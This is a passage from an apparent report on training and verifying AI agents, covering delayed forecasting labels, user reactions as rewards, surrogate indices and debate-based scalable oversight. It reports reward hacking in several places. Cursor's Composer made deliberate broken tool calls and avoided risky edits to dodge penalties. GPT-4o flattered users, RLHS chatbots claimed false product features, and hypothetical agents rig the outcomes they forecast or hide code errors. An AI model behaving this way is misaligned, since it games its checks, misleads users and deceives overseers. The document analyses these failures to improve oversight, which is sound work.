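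Even with such short questions, an average of 36% had no answer available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. With longer questions, training only on the answers that have arrived would waste the other questions and also bias the agent. Suppose developers ask 1,000 questions of the form "Will this happen within 90 days?", and 300 of the events happen, spread evenly over the period. After 30 days, about 100 questions have resolved, all as yes, because a "no" isn't certain until the deadline, so an agent trained on those 100 would learn to always predict yes.

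### A hundred updates at 30 days each

If each training round must wait for its outcomes before the next can start, the total time is the number of rounds times the label delay.

| Label delay | Time for 100 successive updates |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 days |
| 1 week | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 8.2 years |
| 90 days | 25 years |
| 1 year | 100 years |

Future-as-Label's 160 updates would have taken 13 years if each had required a 30-day wait beforehand. A larger budget pays for more questions per round, which reduces noise, but it doesn't make the events happen sooner.

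Developers can overlap the rounds instead. If they send out a new batch of questions every day and train on the batch from 30 days earlier, 100 updates take about 130 days. But each batch then comes from a version of the agent up to 30 updates old, so training may correct habits the agent has already lost, while new habits go unscored for a month.

A standard correction weights each old attempt by how likely the current agent would be to produce it, compared with the old agent. This becomes unreliable for long attempts. If the current agent is just 1% more likely than the old one was to choose each of 1,000 successive tokens, the attempt gets about 21,000 times its normal weight. FutureWorld trained on attempts that were only a day old, so its success is weak evidence that training on month-old attempts would work.

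Asking many questions at once also yields fewer independent labels than it appears to. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues' system wrote, 121 concerned diplomacy over the Gaza war, and a single ceasefire could settle many of them. AlphaBet creates more training tasks from each event by asking for forecasts on several dates before the event resolves, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. The Brier score, in a version for questions with several possible answers where lower is better, fell from 0.731 without training to 0.668 with one date per event and 0.626 with several. However, tasks from the same event all depend on the same outcome, and the first label arrives no sooner.

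Questions that resolve quickly shorten the delay but cover a narrower range of topics. Tomorrow's temperature, football results and commodity prices can be checked within a day, but the effects of a new law or a company's reorganisation can't. An agent might learn general habits from quick questions, such as searching carefully and doubting weak evidence, but FutureWorld tested its agents only on other quick questions.

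### Past events and leaked answers

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made about 52,000 questions from past news rather than train on live events, because waiting for outcomes is too slow. Using past events removes the delay, but it only works if the agent can't find out what happened, which is difficult to guarantee if it can search the web.

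*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 41% of them, at least one page supposedly from before the cutoff revealed the answer. One 2021 question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and the filter let through a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with leaks of this kind, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier penalty of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks.

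Even the order of search results can reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East appear near the top, although the date became associated with such conflict only in 2023.

In training, a leak creates false passes because the agent is rewarded for finding the answer instead of forecasting it. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions whose wording sometimes gave away the answer, its forecasts of new events got worse. To avoid leaks, they and the AlphaBet team use fixed archives of dated news instead of live search. The archives have gaps because Reuters and the Associated Press block the crawler that collects the articles. An agent that trains on the archives also gets no experience of the live web.

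The supply of usable past events is also limited, because they must fall between the end of the model's training data and the present, and newer models have a shorter window. If a model's training data ended six months ago, no one-year forecast made since then can be scored yet. Past events therefore can't provide a new model with labels for the slowest outcomes, where avoiding the wait matters most.

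### When the agent acts

Turtel and colleagues note in Future-as-Label that their events resolve outside the model's control. Proper scoring depends on this because the term *q*(1 − *q*) in the Brier formula above is fixed only if the agent can't change the true chance *q*. Suppose an agent manages a software project and also forecasts whether it will finish on time. If the chance of success is 70%, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.21. If the agent makes sure the project is late and forecasts failure with certainty, the penalty is zero. The score therefore rewards the agent for making the outcome predictable, whether or not the outcome is good.

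Developers could reward the outcome itself, but actions are harder to compare with their alternatives than forecasts are. After the central bank has cut rates, anyone can calculate what a forecast of 60% or 90% would have earned. After an agent has raised a shop's prices and sales have fallen, the records cover only the new prices, and sales might have fallen at the old ones too. Developers can have a coding agent make 64 attempts at a bug from the same starting code, but they can't rerun a company's year to try other decisions.

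One company's annual profit is a poor label for the agent that ran it. Suppose one agent's strategy earns $1 million a year more than another's on average, but competitors, the economy and luck cause each company's annual profit to vary with a standard deviation of $5 million. If each agent runs one company, the better strategy earns more only 56% of the time. The profit also doesn't show which of the agent's thousands of decisions helped.

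AlphaBet has a small version of this problem. In one variant, the agent kept notes from one forecast date to the next, but the algorithm gave the notes no credit for improving later forecasts. That variant did no better than the one without notes. Ye and colleagues think the missing credit may be the reason, though the difference between the two variants is too small to be sure.

Bosse and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask conditional questions, such as whether an outcome will occur if a government adopts a certain policy, but these forecasts don't solve the problem either. The questions resolve only when the condition is met, and even an accurate answer may not describe the policy's effect. For example, shops often cut prices because sales are already falling, so a forecaster could correctly predict low sales after price cuts even if every cut made sales higher than they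 would otherwise have been.

Random assignment can separate an action's effect from the effects of its circumstances. Developers could assign each strategy to companies at random and compare average profits. With the figures above, they would need about 200 companies in each group for the $1 million difference to be twice its standard error. They could train on an early signal such as first-month sales instead of waiting a year, but that signal would be another imperfect grader. If they waited, they would know which strategy was better on average, but the strategies would be a year old by then, and developers would still have no reliable label for what the agent did at any one company.

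## User behaviour as the outcome label

A company that sells an AI agent can use customers' behaviour to judge the agent's work without hiring reviewers. Customers keep or undo the agent's edits, complain or move on to the next request, and return the next day or cancel. The product already records most of this, so an extra label costs almost nothing, and many labels arrive within the hour. These labels can be hard to interpret, though. A programmer may undo a sound edit because the plan changed, or return the next morning because yesterday's fix didn't work.

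### Cursor updates its model every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains a model, Composer, for that agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions. Cursor puts a version of the model into the product, collects billions of tokens of interactions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results look good.

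One cycle takes about five hours. At that pace 100 updates take three weeks, compared with more than eight years if each had to wait for a 30-day outcome. The data also comes from the current version of the model or one very close to it, so Cursor largely avoids training on outdated attempts. But the signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

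Jackson and colleagues give no starting levels or margins of error. If users previously kept 70% of edits and the 2.28% increase is relative, the share kept rose by 1.6 percentage points. With about 6,600 independent edits in each group, that difference would be twice its standard error. Having project maintainers judge all 13,200 edits at $75 each would cost $990,000, whereas Cursor's users decide whether to keep edits as part of their normal work.

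The test is weaker evidence that the code got better. Faster responses alone may have reduced complaints, and the measures resemble the reactions that Cursor used as rewards. An edit also counts as kept if it has a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer learned to exploit how Cursor turned behaviour into rewards. Cursor originally discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer began deliberately making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If an accepted edit earns 1 and a rejected one earns −1, a valid attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded attempt has no effect on training. Breaking the call therefore avoids an expected penalty whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting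 broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise code the model didn't write. This was harder to recognise as a fault because some requests do need clarification. Avoiding risky edits can inflate the measured success rate. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 60 easy requests and 40% of the edits on 40 hard ones. An agent that attempts all 100 requests has 70 edits kept, a success rate of 70%. If it edits only on the easy requests, its success rate rises to 90%, but users get 54 useful edits instead of 70. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less often, and changed the reward.

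Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in live training but also easier to catch, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each hack in effect produces a bug report. This is plausible when a model stops editing files, but much less plausible when users enjoy the hack or can't see it, because they won't complain.

### Engineers' replies as training labels

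*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes users as "the most faithful verifiers" because they know what they wanted. The team tested the idea on 125,528 logged conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at Alibaba.

The engineers rarely gave explicit ratings, so a language model, Qwen-Plus, classified each of their replies as approving of the assistant's previous response, rejecting it or neutral. The model had to quote the words that supported its decision and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied engineers mostly just moved on to their next request.

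The dataset has 535,737 labelled rounds of conversation. If an engineer took ten minutes to judge each one at $150 an hour, the labels would cost $13.4 million. Automatic labelling at an assumed one cent a round would cost about $5,400.

The team compared ways of training on this data. Ordinary imitation teaches the model to reproduce all the assistant's responses, including the rejected ones. Reducing the weight of rejected responses to 0.8 helped slightly, but discarding them completely lowered the average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. A likely reason is that an engineer's "no, revert it" applies to a whole response, most of which may be competent work.

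The most successful method, Span-KTO, makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the model saved before this training. It also trains the model to imitate neutral responses. On Aone-bench, the company's internal software benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% with ordinary imitation to 28.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 54.2% to 59.8%.

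These gains show that the engineers' reactions contain useful information, but not that users are the most faithful verifiers. The 14.8% is measured against a model that learned to copy rejected work, which is a weak baseline. The main comparison includes no model trained on labels from a judge that wasn't given the engineers' replies, so part of the improvement may come from Qwen-Plus's own assessment of the work. The coding benchmarks rely mainly on automatic checks, so the results don't show whether users were happier with the new model.

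The Qwen team did not treat the user as the final authority. Qwen-Plus also recorded whether each engineer's reaction was fair, because an engineer sometimes rejects a response that followed the instructions exactly. The users were senior engineers who could read the code. They are probably the best available judges of whether the assistant understood a request, which tests often miss. They are much less reliable at spotting faults that appear only under heavy use, and a customer who can't program may not notice even an obvious fault.

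The team also argues that user feedback is fairly hard to exploit, because people judge by whether the work is useful to them. The experiment could not test this because it used conversations that had already been recorded, so the model could not try new behaviour on the engineers and learn what they would let through. Cursor's model can do this with users because it is trained live.

User reactions may be more useful for choosing which attempts experts audit. If users rejected 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts in the earlier screening example, including half of the 200 false passes, auditing only the rejected attempts would cost $1,500 per false pass found, a fifth of the cost with random audits. This screen would miss the other half, which passed the tests and also satisfied the user.

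### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations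 may also have contributed. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Several checks failed to stop the release. The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations were good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the users had reacted positively.

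The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people prefer flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then score well in an A/B test based on those ratings. Collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely. The testers' vague unease came from far fewer people but was the better label in this case. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on such grounds even when the A/B tests look good.

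### Immediate satisfaction and later benefit

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A person who asks whether to quit a job may be delighted with an encouraging answer but regret following it six months later, and a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

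Online platforms have compared early and late reactions for years. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In one experiment, Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

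The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and that published research exaggerates them because they make interesting results. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But participants did expect reversals in a few areas, including changes to content quality, and almost everything an AI assistant produces is content. Even two years of activity measures benefit imperfectly, since people also return to things that are bad for them.

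*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a method meant to get later judgements of a chatbot's advice without waiting for the real outcome. After the chatbot gives its advice, a language model simulates what the user does and what happens next. An evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice.

In the researchers' main test, a chatbot advised customers of an online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and only the chatbot could see which of three televisions had it. The researchers scored the outcome at −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable item and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so overpaying reduced the score. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied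 the ratings for training. When smaller chatbots were trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, their ratings rose but the customers' outcomes got worse. Some chatbots claimed that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

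| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots, with the one that misled people scoring slightly higher.

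Hindsight simulation helps because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims, so they can't inflate its prediction of the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. It removes the reward for persuasion, but an agent could still learn which actions have outcomes that the simulator overestimates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain software library never fails, training will favour patches that use it.

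The shop was also an easy case, because the researchers had written the list of product features and the simulator only had to look up the answer. To judge a software patch the same way, the simulator would have to predict how the patch behaves after months of use. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

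Developers can use past records to learn which early signs usually precede a good result, instead of simulating the future. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method that combines an experiment with only early outcomes and a separate set of older records with both early and late outcomes.

Let *Y* be the late outcome, *S* the early outcomes (the surrogates) and *X* what was known about each person beforehand. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the older records, of people with the same early outcomes and background:

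*m*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

The researchers calculate this prediction for everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for people who received the treatment minus the average for those who didn't. If the relationship is linear, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight in the older records and adding the results.

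Suppose a software company wants to know whether an agent's edits still work after a year. In its records, an edit is 30 percentage points more likely to still work if the user kept it for a week and 20 points less likely if the user complained, other things being equal. A new version of the agent raises the share of edits kept for a week by 5 points and lowers the share that draw complaints by 2 points. The predicted gain in the share of edits that still work after a year is 30 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.9 percentage points.

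Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict this figure from early employment, earnings and welfare payments there, using records of 13,725 people in three other counties. The table gives the estimated effect on employment in percentage points.

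| Early data used | Simple average of the effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Measured over 9 years | 6.4 | |

After 18 months, the simple average was nearly twice the true long-term effect because the early gains later faded. The surrogate index was close to the true effect, seven and a half years before the trial's final data were available. The first 18 months are part of the nine-year average and account for about 2 of the 6.4 points, which made the task a little easier. The researchers also needed the nine-year results to find out that 18 months of data was enough and three months was not.

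### The assumption that early signals carry the whole effect

The method relies on random assignment, or something equivalent, and on two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones, so people with the same background and early outcomes do equally well later whether or not they received the treatment. *Comparability* means that early outcomes predict late ones equally well in the older records and in the new experiment.

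Neither assumption can be checked from the early data and the old records alone. Athey and colleagues could test surrogacy because they had the full nine years of GAIN data. After accounting for the first 18 months, they estimated the programme's remaining effect on employment at 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is consistent with zero. Comparability held less well. Employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than the early outcomes and people's backgrounds would predict, although a uniform difference like this cancels out when treated and untreated people are compared. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same 18 months of data would be compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

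Technology companies have had mixed results predicting long-term outcomes from early user behaviour. At Netflix, according to *PROXIMA* (2026), predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days across 200 A/B tests. But the precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five of the changes favoured by the early data would not have qualified on the later data. Sigerson and colleagues report that many platform experts distrust indices built from ordinary usage records. People with more free time use a product more both this week and next year, so early use predicts later use even where increasing early use would not increase later use. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

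### Training an agent on the index

An agent trained on a surrogate index is rewarded for producing the early signals by any route that works, whereas nobody designed GAIN to score well on such an index. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advert gets clicks without creating interest, so clicks no longer predict purchases.

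A coding agent could do the same by writing code that hides its own errors. For example, when a payment fails, the program displays a success message. The user sees no error, so they keep the edit and don't complain. The fault shows up months later, when the accounts don't balance. The table uses invented figures to show the effect on the index.

| | Before training on the index | After training on the index |
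|---|---|---|
| Edits with good early signals | 70% | 90% |
| Of those, still working after a year | 85% | 60% |
| Of the rest, still working after a year | 30% | 30% |
| Working after a year, as predicted by the index | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| Actually working after a year | 68.5% | 57% |

The index predicts an improvement of 11 points, but the real result is 11.5 points worse. Surrogacy fails because the new agent affects the late outcome in a way that the early signals don't record. Comparability also fails because the old records come from an agent that didn't hide errors.

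Athey and colleagues recommend using several early signals, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, because a treatment is less likely to distort all of them. Using several signals should also make them harder for an agent to game. But if the reward includes every signal, training favours behaviour that satisfies all of them at once, such as hiding an error.

Optimising against an index can work when the options are limited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used actual revenue over 18 months to compare rules for targeting customers. Rules that maximised early revenue directly did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, while rules based on the surrogate index gave better results. But a targeting rule only chooses which customers get an existing offer, whereas a coding agent can write a program unlike anything in the old records.

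Developers could keep some signals out of training and use them only for checks, or recalculate the index with records from the current agent. Recalculating it means waiting for the late outcome, and by then the company will have replaced that agent. The workshop's participants concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. A company could leave a random group of users on the old version for a year, but those users would miss any real improvements.

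Longer tasks also reduce the number of reactions. An engineer who responds to 20 short edits a day supplies 100 labels in a working week, but only one if the agent spends the week on a single project. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. How clear it is depends on how closely the user looks, and a customer who receives a week's work may try the main features and accept the rest unread.

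## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge, or could not afford to judge, alone. Debate is one of the main proposals. One AI system defends a piece of work, another attacks it, and a person rules only on their final point of disagreement.

Suppose an agent reads a company's 1,048,576 invoices and reports that they add up to $48,200,000. The true total is $48,199,100, because the agent read one $100 invoice as $1,000. At a minute per invoice, a person would need about 17,500 hours to check the total, which would cost $2.6 million at $150 an hour.

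In a debate, the system that defends the total (Alice, in papers on the subject) gives separate totals for the first and second halves of the invoices. The person checks that the two figures add up to $48,200,000. If they do and the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the opposing system, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob chooses again. Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute, so after 20 rounds only one is left. The person opens it and sees that it is for $100.

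At half a minute for each addition and a minute for the invoice, the judge has spent 11 minutes, which costs $27.50. If Alice's total had been right, Alice could have given correct figures in every round, and Bob would have ended up disputing an invoice that the agent had read correctly. Bob's win therefore labels the original report as wrong. If the training grader had accepted the $48,200,000, the label marks a false pass. But Bob can win only if it knows which half contains the error.

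### The first theorem and its unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training AI systems through debate. In the general version, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. After training, a company can use the answers without holding the debates. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs testing.

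They also proved that in an idealised debate, where both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could only confirm answers that come with a short, checkable proof. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, there are about 10³⁰ numbers, but halving the range 100 times leaves a single number for the judge to test.

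Alice would still have to do the counting, and the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with human debates an analogy. In their only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels.

### A fixed number of human judgements

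*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that an honest debater limited to a realistic amount of computing can win against an opponent with no such limit. One model writes out the complete argument, the other names one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions people have to answer stays constant however long the argument is. Someone training a model to draft contracts, for example, could show a human rater the same small number of sentences from a contract of any length. The method requires the first model to write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time.

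A constant amount of human judgment can still be large, particularly when people disagree. One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

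In the published protocol, "close enough" means within 1/600, even when small changes in people's judgements have little effect on the final answer. In that case, the protocol calls for roughly 20 million ratings, which would cost about $50 million at a minute each. A proof doesn't need the smallest possible constants, so a better analysis might greatly reduce the number of ratings, but even an ordinary survey with a margin of 1/600 needs about 360,000 answers. The number of ratings also grows with the square of the answer's sensitivity to people's judgements, so an answer that is ten times as sensitive requires a hundred times as many.

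### At most 43 bits for a trillion gates

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much the judge has to read. It describes a calculation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits, zeros or ones, into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate. The other, Bob, then gives the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs.

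If the circuit has *s* gates, the gate's number takes log₂(*s*) bits. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, about 1.1 trillion, the judge reads at most 43 bits. Checking every gate in that circuit at one per second would take about 35,000 years. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to what the judge reads.

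Halving the dispute step by step, as in the invoice example, can require the judge to read more. In a related protocol in the same paper, the debaters trace a path from the circuit's output back to one input, and the judge reads the whole path. For a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels, the judge could have to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 if Alice writes out every value first.

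The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest one plays perfectly, so Bob always finds the wrong gate. Everyone must know the circuit and agree that it computes the right thing, and the judge must read the bits correctly. The theorem also leaves out the cost of what Alice writes. If Alice were a language model that used one token per gate, writing the 1.1 trillion values would cost about $16.5 million at the earlier price of $15 per million tokens. The paper leaves open whether the judge of a debate between real language models could read as little as the theorem predicts.

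### The price of the last question

The theorem counts queries, the individual pieces of information the judge looks up. Reading a bit takes almost no effort, but settling a dispute about an agent's work often requires answering a question about the world. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* counts a human judgement, a web search or a sensor reading as a single step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software in which the last question is easy for the judge to answer. Bob claims that a function in Alice's code returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob objects to a step that uses an outside library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the version running in production is different. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest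 of the code.

Other disputes would end in questions that cost far more. The prices below are illustrative and value people's time at $150 an hour.

| The last question | How the judge settles it | Price | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of a library is running? | Looks it up in five minutes | $12.50 | None |
| Does a study have a clear methodological flaw? | Has a specialist read it for two hours | $300 | A day |
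| Does a program slow down after a week of heavy use? | Runs it on rented servers | $1,000 | A week |
| Do patients miss fewer appointments with a new booking system? | Runs a trial at 20 clinics | $200,000 | Six months |

Each row is one query, but the last costs 16,000 times as much as the first. Debate can reduce the number of experiments, but not the cost or duration of each one. The theorems also give debaters no incentive to choose cheap questions. A developer could charge them for expensive ones, but a dishonest Alice might then base the argument on claims that Bob can't afford to test.

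### Obfuscated arguments

Bob may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates it with prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a very large number is prime, but if it is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a fast way to find those primes.

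Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Alice and Bob, the opposing system, can both run a quick primality test, so both know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob must still pick a range, which Alice then divides into ten smaller ones. After about 300 rounds, the judge checks a single number that is almost certainly not a factor, and Alice wins with a false claim.

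An agent could produce such an argument by accident. It might split a large program into parts and claim that each is correct, when a test of the whole program shows that something is wrong but not where. The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step, which she could not do for 10³⁰⁰ divisions. For software, though, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

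### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and a person judges the claim left at the end.

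In the prime-number example, Bob first gives a low probability that the number is prime. Bob then gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, but remains certain that one of them does. If Alice picks a range, it probably contains no factor, and Bob's estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that range into ten in the same way, the next error is about one point. Alice gains little because neither debater can find the flaw.

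Bob's method works only if the number of subclaims per round, *q*, is small. The bound on Bob's computation grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is about 164,000 for five subclaims and 11 billion for ten.

An honest Alice must also make a *stable* argument. An argument is stable with constant *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. If the conclusion requires all 20 steps to be right, *ρ* is 20, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong. If the conclusion needs support from only a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, *ρ* is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

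The protocol rejects true claims if Alice has only unstable arguments for them, because it can't distinguish such claims from false ones with a hidden flaw. It therefore produces some false fails in order to avoid false passes. This could be a serious limitation for software, where one bad line can break a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply enough tests that the case for the code never depends on a single one. Extra evidence helps less if all of it shares the same error, which is a particular danger in AI-run research whose conclusions people can't easily check.

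An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as co-authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The corrected version's guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol could still reach the wrong answer on some of them.

### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol that gives a guarantee for each question. In its example, an AI agent has written a social-science paper and has to justify a statistical assumption. Suppose the assumption is acceptable if a majority of 99 published papers soundly support it, and Alice claims that 66 do. Bob picks one of the 66 at random to check. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims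 are false and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one.

Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument if he can show that its conclusion depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice claims that just 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. He can instead show that the argument exceeds an agreed limit on sensitivity, and Alice loses immediately.

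Alice may need further evidence to show that a paper is sound, which adds another level to the argument. If there are *d* levels, each with sensitivity *ρ*, one debate has at least a 1/*ρᵈ* chance of catching a false claim. The table shows how many debates are needed for a 95% chance of catching the claim when *ρ* is 4. It assumes that a person answers the last question of each debate in five minutes, at a cost of $12.50.

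| Levels | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed | Price of the judgements | Claims at the bottom, with 99 per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | $138 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | $588 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | $2,388 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | $38,338 | 9.5 billion |

This is far less than checking every claim but far more than the 43 bits of the circuit theorem, where Bob always finds the mistake. It also depends on stability, because if every claim on every level had to be true, *ρ* would equal the number of claims per split and sampling would save nothing.

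Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can only ask what people would judge, without examining how they reach their judgements, can do much better on a given argument. But their limit applies to the total number of questions that Bob and people answer. A model that predicts human judgement well could examine thousands of claims and show a person only one that it expects them to reject. Most of the cost would then be computing time, and the label would depend on how accurate the model's predictions are.

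*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, removes the opponent and has a single system prove its work to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one version requires the result to hold even if a small share of the judgements are wrong, a condition similar to stability.

### People judging debates about short stories

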